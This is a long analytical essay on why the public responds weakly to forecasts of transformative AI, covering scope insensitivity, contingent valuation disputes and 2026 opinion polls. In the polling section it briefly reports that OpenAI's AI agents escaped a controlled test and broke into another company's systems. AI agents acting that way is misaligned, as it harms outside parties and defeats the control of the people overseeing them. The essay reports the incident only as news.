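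The worked example shows why this reserve can be reasonable. If a skilled writer can make 90% of true predictions and 90% of false ones sound convincing, a prediction that had a 2% probability of being true still has a 2% probability after the writer has argued for it convincingly.

But people who follow the policy keep the views they started with, whether or not those views are right. The policy applies just as much to reassuring arguments, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's about diffusion, which few people can check. Many people defer to experts instead, but this works less well when the experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he later co-wrote AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. This is consistent with the policy, because someone who has studied a subject for years can judge an argument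 by more than how convincing it feels.

### A small chance of a vast change

People who see a bias in this reserve reply that an unlikely outcome is still possible. The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a paradox in which people who are uncertain enough about a danger act as if they were sure of being safe. It compares them with the "base-raters" whom the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020. Base-raters accepted that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially but expected the worst outcomes not to happen, because most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. This way of thinking, which Cowen noted is often more reliable than expert opinion, failed badly that month.

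One striking failure doesn't discredit a rule that usually works, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. COVID-19 also differed from most predicted upheavals in that anyone could watch the case numbers double. This suggests that people should abandon the base rate when they can see the predicted change under way, but AI's effects on daily life are much harder to interpret than a case count.

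The objection from first occurrences is more general. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that if past failures were enough to dismiss a prediction, nobody could ever expect a change greater than any before it. It gives chess as an example. David Levy, a strong player, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Levy's bet was a good one, but he could not have learned from winning it in 1978 how much longer people would stay ahead.

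A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to estimate how likely a prediction is to be right when all earlier ones have failed. If something has failed to happen in all of *n* trials, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After fifty failed predictions of upheaval, the chance that the next one is right would be 1 in 52, or just under 2%. A record of failures makes the next prediction unlikely to be right but can't reduce its probability to zero. Such a record is even weaker evidence against human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true.

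This objection defeats the argument that dismisses transformative AI only because such predictions have always failed. It doesn't make the prediction any likelier, since almost everyone who wrongly predicted upheaval also predicted something unprecedented. Forecasters still need evidence about AI itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe rest on neither comparable past cases nor a precise model. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are shaky too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter above 40%, yet few people think governments should ignore the danger.

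How much attention a small probability deserves depends on what a person can do about it. Suppose a translator thinks there is an 8% chance that AI will cost her $200,000 in future earnings, and that a $1,000 course would prevent a tenth of that loss, or $20,000. The course is worth taking because its expected benefit is 8% of $20,000, or $1,600. At 2%, the expected benefit would be only $400, so she should not take it. Emptying her pension would be a mistake at either probability, since she would probably need it, and GZERO Media advises people to go on saving for retirement. A government that also put the probability at 8% could justify doing far more, because it can pay for precautions that would protect millions of people. The translator's calculation also assumes that someone can tell her which course would help. If nobody can, she should respond to an 8% chance the same way as to a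 2% chance.

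## Do people ignore size, or do the questions make them seem to?

The claim that people ignore size rests largely on surveys like the one in the Atlanta malls, where shoppers offered about $80 whether 2,000 birds or 200,000 were at stake. If those shoppers gave a sensible answer to a badly written question, we learn little about the human mind from the result. Someone unmoved by an AI forecast may also be giving a sensible answer to a bad question. Economists have argued over such surveys for decades, partly because large sums came to depend on them.

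### Who paid for the research

Most Americans would never visit Prince William Sound, the part of Alaska that the Exxon Valdez polluted in 1989, but many cared about it. Economists use the term "passive use value" for what a place is worth to people who don't use it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, shows how much this value mattered. One estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million, while a survey put the amount Americans would pay to avoid another such spill at about $3 billion.

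The survey used contingent valuation, the same method as the bird study. In the year of the spill, a federal appeals court confirmed that damages could include passive use value if someone could measure it reliably, which made the soundness of the survey method a legal question.

Alaska paid for the $3 billion estimate. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) delivered it to the state's attorney general in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. Exxon saw the results and settled for a similar sum, about two-thirds of it for cleanup and restoration. Exxon then held a conference to present the research it had sponsored, including the bird study.

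Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Richard Carson led the economic part of the government's case against Exxon and discloses that he has since worked on such claims for public agencies. His earlier review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), lists critics who testified for oil and chemical companies, including Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jerry Hausman and William Desvousges, who led the bird study.

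### The embedding effect

Kahneman had doubts before the spill. At a government workshop in 1984, he showed the graph behind the claim that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up the lakes in one region. Textbooks still repeated the example a decade later. But Carson read the values off the graph and found that people had offered about 50% more for all of Ontario. He adds that Kahneman never published a statistical test of the difference.

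Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, made the better-known case. In a short telephone survey, they asked three groups of people about public goods of different breadth. Each group named a sum for one good and then said how much of it should go to narrower goods within it. The average answers were:

| Good, from broadest to narrowest | Group of 66 | Group of 78 | Group of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
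| Environmental services | $136 | not asked | not asked |
| Better disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | not asked |
| Better rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Kahneman and Knetsch found that people who considered rescue equipment alone valued it at $123, but people who first considered environmental services as a whole valued it at only $14, a drop called the embedding effect. The groups' first answers were also similar, although the goods they were valuing differed greatly in size. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing.

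Carson thinks the table mixes two things that economists should keep separate. Ordinary economic theory predicts the drop from $123 to $14, because people who buy a good as part of a package have to divide their money among everything in it. Only the amounts people named first are relevant to scope insensitivity, and Carson doubts that anyone who heard "environmental services" took it to include disaster preparedness. In the remaining comparison, the broader good did get more: $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for the rescue equipment within it, with medians of $50 and $25. Each group had fewer than 80 people, so I would not base a theory of the mind on either reading.

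### The panel's demand

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for oil-spill claims, asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could trust these surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) said that the shoppers' similar answers in the bird study raised serious questions about whether people were answering rationally, even though the panel knew the shoppers had read percentages that made the three versions look alike.

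The panel nevertheless decided that a good survey could give a court a starting point. It wanted long interviews, preferably face to face, in which people vote for or against a programme at a stated cost instead of inventing a figure. It also said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers varied too little with the size of the damage. Researchers turned this requirement into the scope test, in which one group values a smaller version of a good, another group values a larger version, and the survey passes only if the larger version is valued more highly.

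### How much should the answer rise?

A sensible person's offer will usually grow more slowly than the good, for one thing because money runs out. Suppose a household has $500 a year for good causes and will give 16% of whatever is left for each 2,000 birds it can save. For *k* lots of 2,000 birds, it offers

offer = $500 × (1 − 0.84ᵏ)

The offers are then $80 for 2,000 birds, $413 for 20,000 and almost the whole $500 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raises the offer only about sixfold, without anyone making a mistake. But the Atlanta shoppers' offers hardly rose at all. A budget could explain that only if households had about $80 for all of nature and spent all of it on the first ponds they heard about. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results mostly fit neither an explanation based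 on budgets nor the idea that people pay for a warm feeling.

Diminishing value is another good reason why willingness to pay might grow slowly with size. The first birds saved may matter more than later ones, and sometimes more of a good thing is worse. When a survey asked Californians about raising the water in Mono Lake in three steps, they valued the second step more than the first but the third much less than either. The third would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. But value normally declines gradually, as Arrow and colleagues point out. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and nothing more to save another 198,000 needs a reason why the value of saving more birds drops to zero after the first 2,000.

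So an exponent below 1 is not an error in itself. The standard is stricter when people pay to reduce their own small risk of death, because cutting the risk by twice as much does twice as much good and a few dollars won't strain anyone's budget. The fourfold rise in payments for a six-hundredfold difference in the risk from drinking water is hard to defend by that standard. Carson accepts that people handle very small risks badly in surveys, and notes that they also do so when buying insurance.

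### Carson's defence

Carson found more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and offered reliably more for the larger amount. In 19 of them, passive use was probably important, as it was with the birds. His table lists only studies that found this effect, so it shows that people can respond to size when they see only one amount, but not how often they do. Smith and Osborne pooled existing estimates in *Do Contingent Valuation Estimations Pass a 'Scope' Test?* and, according to Carson, found that the value people put on clearer air in national parks varied systematically with the size of the improvement.

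Carson's table includes two of Exxon's own studies, which he counts as passes after reanalysing the data. In one, people valued wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. Exxon's researchers found no reliable difference, but their test didn't account for which area was largest. Carson and a colleague tested whether offers rose with acreage and found that they did. People in the same study offered an average of $28.54 to protect one area and $78.90 to protect all 57, which together covered about ten times as much land. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44, far more sensitivity than in the bird study.

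The other was a rerun of the bird survey in which 87 people thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, which looks like noise. Without the two largest answers, they become $54, $62 and $88. Dropping answers after seeing the data is questionable, but the medians, which extreme answers barely affect, also rose from $25 to $30 to $50. Carson also reanalysed the original mall survey. With the extreme answers trimmed, offers rose reliably with the percentage of birds saved, but not at every step. He concludes that the mall survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

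He blames most failures on the surveys. Some had too few participants, and some described the good so vaguely that people treated it as a symbol of something larger. Others offered versions that people could not tell apart. For example, someone asked to pay for a habitat that protects two endangered species may reasonably assume that the other three living there will also benefit. An early survey about toxic substances in fish found no difference between a partial and a complete information programme, but a difference appeared after the researcher made the questions clearer.

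People may also doubt that anyone will deliver the larger good. People in Kentucky valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe a plan to save every farm would work.

The economist Michael Hanemann made the most direct check on the bird study. He repeated it in shopping malls in 2008, but told one group that 1% of the bird population was at risk and the other 10%. Carson reports that the second group offered substantially more. This suggests that the original shoppers were responding to the percentages, which were all tiny. They might still not have responded to the number of birds alone, given that people in the refugee-camp experiment cared about the proportion saved.

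### Rising, but by enough?

Critics reply that Carson's test is too easy. If enough people take part, a study can pass when the average offer rises only from $80 to $85 for a good a hundred times larger. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for studies that let them judge the size of the increase and found only three. They concluded that the response was too small in all three, including one that had passed the ordinary scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who ran that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misinterpreted it and that their criticisms were therefore invalid.

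Desvousges and his co-authors favour an adding-up test, which allows for diminishing value. Suppose people would pay $40 to protect half of a coast and $50 to protect all of it. Their answers pass a scope test because they would pay more for the whole coast. People who have already paid $40 to protect the first half should then offer $10 to protect the rest. If they offer $35, the total for the two halves is $75, which is $25 more than people would pay for the whole coast at once, and diminishing value cannot explain the difference.

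Carson objects that the adding-up test asks people to imagine they have already received and paid for half a coast, which they find hard. He also cites an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza. This defends surveys well, because it shows that people are no less consistent in them than with everyday goods, but it also suggests that people do misjudge size. Bishop (2018) likewise notes that embedding effects appear with private goods and in real transactions. If people are inconsistent even about familiar goods, badly written survey questions can't be the whole explanation.

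Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, argues that the old problems with contingent valuation surveys remain after twenty years of research, and that public decisions should give these surveys zero weight until someone solves the problems. The OECD quotes his conclusion that people "invent their answers on the fly". That seems too strong given Carson's review, because invented answers would not keep rising with the size of the good.

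More recent work has not ended the argument. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. In their basic analysis, the amounts differed reliably only between a small spill and a very large one. Whitehead (2024), a defender of the method, conceded in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that he had made a mistake in his earlier criticism of Desvousges and his co-authors, but maintained that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged.

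### One size or several

Both sides agree that when the same person values several sizes of a good, they almost always offer more for the larger ones. Kahneman thought economists had overlooked scope insensitivity because they had usually asked each person about several sizes. In his view, people who see two sizes simply try to be consistent. The answers about Mono Lake show that they can do more than that. If people had merely been offering more for more water, they would have valued the third step too.

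Psychologists use the term "separate evaluation" for judging an option alone and "joint evaluation" for judging options side by side. Christopher Hsee, who co-wrote the panda study, attributed differences between the two kinds of judgment to how easily people can evaluate a number. In one of his experiments, people priced second-hand music dictionaries. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was in perfect condition than if it had many more entries but a torn cover, while those who saw both preferred the one with more entries. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have until they see another one.

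A shopper who doesn't know how many waterfowl there are, or how many usually die, can't tell whether 200,000 deaths is a lot. This insensitivity comes from missing knowledge, so even someone whose feelings were perfectly proportionate to the size of the loss would show it.

Some distortion remains even when people can compare sizes. In the brain-scanner study, each participant set budgets for flood projects of very different sizes, yet the budgets rose only about sixfold. Seeing several sizes seems to help people rank them more than it helps them judge how far apart they are.

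Arrow and colleagues rejected asking each person about several sizes, because it would force the answers to differ without making them realistic. But they noted that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. They therefore suggested that the government value a few standard oil spills, from small to large, so that researchers could later ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of the standard ones.

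### Forecasts without a scale

People nearly always hear AI forecasts one at a time. When listeners hear on the radio that growth could reach 30% a year, few know that 2% is normal or that 5% would be extraordinary. The word "transformative" is even harder for them to judge than "much less than 1%" was for the shoppers. If Hsee is right, listeners will react to what they can judge, such as how worried the speaker sounds, and the size of the forecast will make little difference. They might still rank two forecasts correctly if they heard them together.

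Carson's defence is less reassuring here than for surveys. The Alaska study used a 39-page questionnaire, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs. People who respond to size when given that much detail may well not respond to it in a news bulletin, and most of what they hear about AI is closer to the mall survey. The fault would then lie mainly in how forecasters describe the change, which is easier to fix than a limit on human feeling.

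The Kentucky horse farm example suggests another reason why reactions to AI might look flat. Suppose one group hears that AI will double the size of the economy within a decade and gives this a 50% chance. Another group hears that the economy will grow to eleven times its present size in that time and gives this only a 5% chance. The expected gain is half the present economy in both cases, so the two groups could reasonably react alike. A researcher who recorded only how concerned they were would see scope insensitivity, even though the second group had noticed the size of the claim and believed it less for that reason.

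## What ordinary people expect of AI and how worried they are

Every explanation of why people react so little to AI forecasts assumes that they do, and polls support this only in part. By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them and that they wanted its makers to slow down. Yet few ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them, and the public expected a smaller change than experts did.

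### Worry in the autumn of 2026

The polls followed months of bad news about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts that over the summer OpenAI revealed its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger backed his warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

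A few days later, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the widely reported total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

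Other pollsters worded the question about extinction differently and got very different results. Politico and the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September how great the risk was. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October to rate several possible consequences of AI. A third saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Argument, an American magazine, ran its poll from 29 May to 3 June, before the summer's incidents. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reported that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

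| Answer | Poll in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 38% |
| A significant risk or near certainty that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 37% |
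| A high risk of human extinction | ABC News, October | 33% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May and June | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, September | 17% |

The middle rows are more useful than the top and bottom ones, which could be picked to portray the public as terrified or calm. Between about a quarter and two-fifths of Americans see extinction as a serious prospect, however the pollster phrases the question. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary people simply refuse to believe in a disaster they have never seen.

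### What "very concerned" leaves out

We can't tell from these answers how large a change people have in mind. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and someone who puts the chance at 60% could both sensibly say they are "very concerned", because that was the strongest answer Quinnipiac offered. So could someone who is thinking mainly of scams and fake videos.

Quinnipiac also asked everyone about a danger of the same size, a threat to human survival, so its poll can't test for scope insensitivity, however many people are concerned. To do that, a pollster would have to vary the size of the danger, perhaps by asking one random group about AI that might kill thousands of people and another about AI that might kill everyone.

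In the ABC News poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 33% that it would end the human race. Only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, while 38% saw little or no chance of that. More people therefore saw a high risk of extinction than a big chance of higher productivity.

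The forecasts of explosive growth depend on an enormous rise in output. Someone who doubts that AI will raise productivity at all isn't imagining an economy 13.8 times larger, however frightened they are. They may be picturing a dangerous machine in a world that otherwise works much as it does now, as we would expect if people build their picture of the future from familiar parts. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because they might have read "more productive" as a question about workers' diligence.

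The speed of AI bothers people too. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes respondents including Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, who expects to lose his job to a stream of self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. He also mentions the film *Terminator* and adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His remarks can't show what Americans in general think, but he pictures the future using a road he knows and a film he has seen, and his last remark suggests that he feels powerless to affect what happens.

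People who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not end it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% preferred slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. However, telephone respondents give up nothing by agreeing, which is also a long-standing criticism of willingness-to-pay surveys.

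### How little the summer changed

Americans' expectations of harm from AI changed little between spring and autumn, though they should have shifted if people were responding to events. Quinnipiac asked in both seasons whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*), compared with 53% in September.

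The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the September one a margin of 3.5. The margin on the difference between them is

√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points

so a drop of two points is well within what chance would produce, and so would a small rise have been. Reuters/Ipsos found a slight movement the other way. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March, but that difference may also be chance.

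The larger shift came between April 2025 and March 2026, before AI agents broke into computer systems in the summer of 2026. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, and the share who thought it would reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points, to 70%.

The flat result fits the disaster research fairly well. People judge a warning by what they can see around them, and the hacked company was not their employer or their bank. But they may also have answered correctly. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, which a break-in at a technology company hardly affects, even if it is an alarming sign for the next ten years. The question about human survival would be a better test, but its 73% can't show a change without an earlier poll that used the same wording.

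### Sweden in 2024

Americans aren't unusual in believing that AI could bring enormous changes. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, chose a period for it, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

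| Development | Share who expected it |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

In the last two rows, more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected human-level machines, which is strange because a machine far more intelligent than people ought to be able to do their jobs. The answers could be consistent, since a system could escape human control without being able to do physical work such as installing a bathroom. But it seems at least as likely that many people already had a picture of a runaway machine from films and news, but not of an economy in which machines can do all the work.

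People in the survey expected medical advances within six to ten years and human-level AI in more than 20 years. Even for such a large change, a date that distant would make a calm response reasonable. Someone who expects machines to match people in the late 2040s has little reason to change careers now.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their answers. About 47% were mostly optimistic, 11% expected little benefit or harm, and 42% expected both great benefits and great harm. Of that last group, roughly four in five expected medical breakthroughs and two in three expected uncontrollable superintelligence. People with more education were more likely to be in the optimistic group. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and they answered two years before the American polls, so the results can't show what Swedes think now.

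### A smaller change than experts expect

Yes-or-no questions about major change leave its size vague. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel about size more directly. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

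Panellists each assigned probabilities to different levels of AI impact by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that works like the Richter scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The institute then calculated the average expected level for each group.

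| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

This is the closest these surveys come to measuring how large an impact people expect from AI, and the public's average is much nearer to credit cards than to electricity. The experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above, which is roughly where AI would count as transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The public's views also changed the least over the nine months.

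Scope insensitivity doesn't easily explain this gap. The scale shows several sizes side by side, which helped people rank them in the survey experiments, and the question hardly involves feelings. People may be picturing a smaller change, or they may have judged that most predicted revolutions turn out smaller than promised. We can't tell which from the average, because someone who expects a modest technology and someone who sees a small chance of a vast one could give the same number.

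Superforecasters expected AI to bring a bigger change than the public did, and 69.8% of them thought its effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. People who are more worried about AI do not necessarily expect it to change more, which is another reason not to treat the 73% as a measure of how much change people expect.

### How fast, and who has been too slow

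The institute also asked how long a software task AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take to do it. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

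On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months of the year left, but only by six minutes. The experts' forecast was just 18 minutes above the new result.

The groups disagreed far more about when AI would manage 8-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Two checks compare these dates with each group's own forecast for 2026. One continues the growth the group predicted for that year at the same percentage rate, and the other adds a fixed number of hours per period, as someone who treats exponential growth as linear would.

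| Group | If the percentage rate continues | If growth is a straight line | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | End of 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date matches a straight-line projection. The public's date is eight years later than even that projection, so exponential growth bias can't fully explain it. People must also expect progress to slow sharply, or have answered the two questions without connecting them. The medians may come from different people, and progress could still slow sharply. But the public's view of the near future was close to the experts', and the two groups differed only on the longer-term question.

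Forecast dates also depend on how the question defines artificial general intelligence. The median expert expected it by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. The institute's definition required a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could transform much of office work long before it met that definition, so the date is a poor guide to when people's lives would start to change.

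### Growth if AI advances quickly

On economic growth, however, Karger and colleagues found that experts and the public had the same median forecast. Economists, AI company employees, the general public and every other group surveyed expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. This is above the usual official forecasts of about 2%, but it would not be a transformative change. If the median member of the public underestimates the economic effects of AI, so does the median AI company employee.

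They also asked everyone to assume rapid progress by 2030, with AI that could shorten years of research to months or days, outperform any freelance programmer or paralegal, and write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots could help in any home or factory. For this scenario, the experts' combined forecast was economic growth of only about 4% a year. They expected the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the drop, or around 10 million jobs.

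The scenario's wording complicates these answers. It combines advances that might come years apart, so no scenario exactly matches the views of a forecaster who expects brilliant software but clumsy robots. Karger and colleagues told people to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance. They also explained that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that law, custom or the difficulty of fitting it into organisations might delay its use. A forecaster who took this into account could therefore accept every capability in the list and still answer 4%.

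That makes it hard to call the low figure a failure of imagination. To explain their overall forecasts, the economists cited an ageing population, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Someone with no training in economics may reach a similar forecast with much less reasoning.

The groups differ in the policies they support. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for the effects of AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The general public supported both the narrow measures and the broad ones. Ordinary people are willing to back very large policies, though perhaps without having worked out the cost. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, made this point about her magazine's poll, in which people could have taken a basic income to mean $15,000 a year or $50,000.

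### Other people's jobs

People who expect a change may still not expect it to affect them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. The ABC News poll of October 2026 found a similar but milder gap, with 57% saying AI was bad for society and 49% saying it was bad for them personally.

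People can be right both that AI will eliminate many jobs and that their own jobs are safe, so this contrast is not necessarily evidence of normalcy bias. If AI eliminated one job in ten, many people would lose their jobs, but nine workers in ten would be right to think theirs safe. To show a bias, a pollster would have to ask people what share of jobs will disappear and how likely they are to lose their own, then compare the averages. The gap between people's views of AI's effects on themselves and on society can also be explained without bias, because someone can find a chatbot useful at work and think it harms schools.

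Voters seem to respond differently once a job is visibly exposed to AI. Jain found that they opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already had the most contact with AI. This is consistent with the disaster research on visible signs of danger.

### Low on the list, except next door

Voting is a stricter test of concern than answering a telephone poll, because voters may have to give up one priority for another. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote in November. The economy was very important to 84% of them. AI was very important to 44%, ranking eleventh, just below gun policy. It mattered more to people voting for Democrats (54%) than to those voting for Republicans (34%).

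Pew's poll let voters call every issue on its list very important. The Argument's poll made them choose two, and only 6% chose AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but left it out of their top two, while only about 2% thought so and included it. So around 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters chose AI.

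This result comes closest to the flat response that scope insensitivity predicts. People who said the outcome was likely had about the same priorities as other people, even though the stakes could hardly be larger. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

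A more charitable explanation is that voters rank issues partly by whether their vote can affect them, and 49% of Americans told ABC News that they trusted neither party to handle AI. If both candidates seem equally unable to deal with a danger, it makes sense to choose between them on other issues, such as the price of food. Many would, however, vote on AI if they saw a difference between the candidates. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) that seven in ten preferred a candidate who wanted guardrails to one who wanted to press ahead.

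The exit polls of 3 November are only weak evidence that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's list of top concerns: the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, so AI was probably not an option. CBS News (2026) also asked voters to pick from a list, and the economy and the state of democracy came first. In that poll, more voters thought AI would harm society than help it.

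Data centres, the buildings where AI models run, were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that limited data centres or related construction.

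Survey researchers had asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, noise and other effects on daily life in 15%, and higher utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. So most of this opposition can't count as a response to forecasts of transformative AI, and it would be a mistake to interpret the votes as a judgement on superintelligence.

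Unlike extinction, a data centre has an address, makes noise that residents can hear, and is something they can act on by voting. Quarantelli thought a warning needed much the same things before people would act on it. The image account of scope insensitivity can also explain why people respond differently to the two, because a noisy data centre beside a school is easier to picture than the end of humanity. Diminishing feeling cannot explain the difference, since on that account extinction would still feel worse than a noisy building nearby.

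### What investors expect

If muted reactions came only from inattention or poll wording, professionals who lose money when they are wrong should not share them. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking for muted reactions in long-term interest rates. Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors.

Their argument uses a standard relation between saving and growth. In a simple form, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

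*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer. People who expect to be far richer in ten years would rather spend now than save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save either. Both the hopeful and the catastrophic forecast should therefore raise interest rates.

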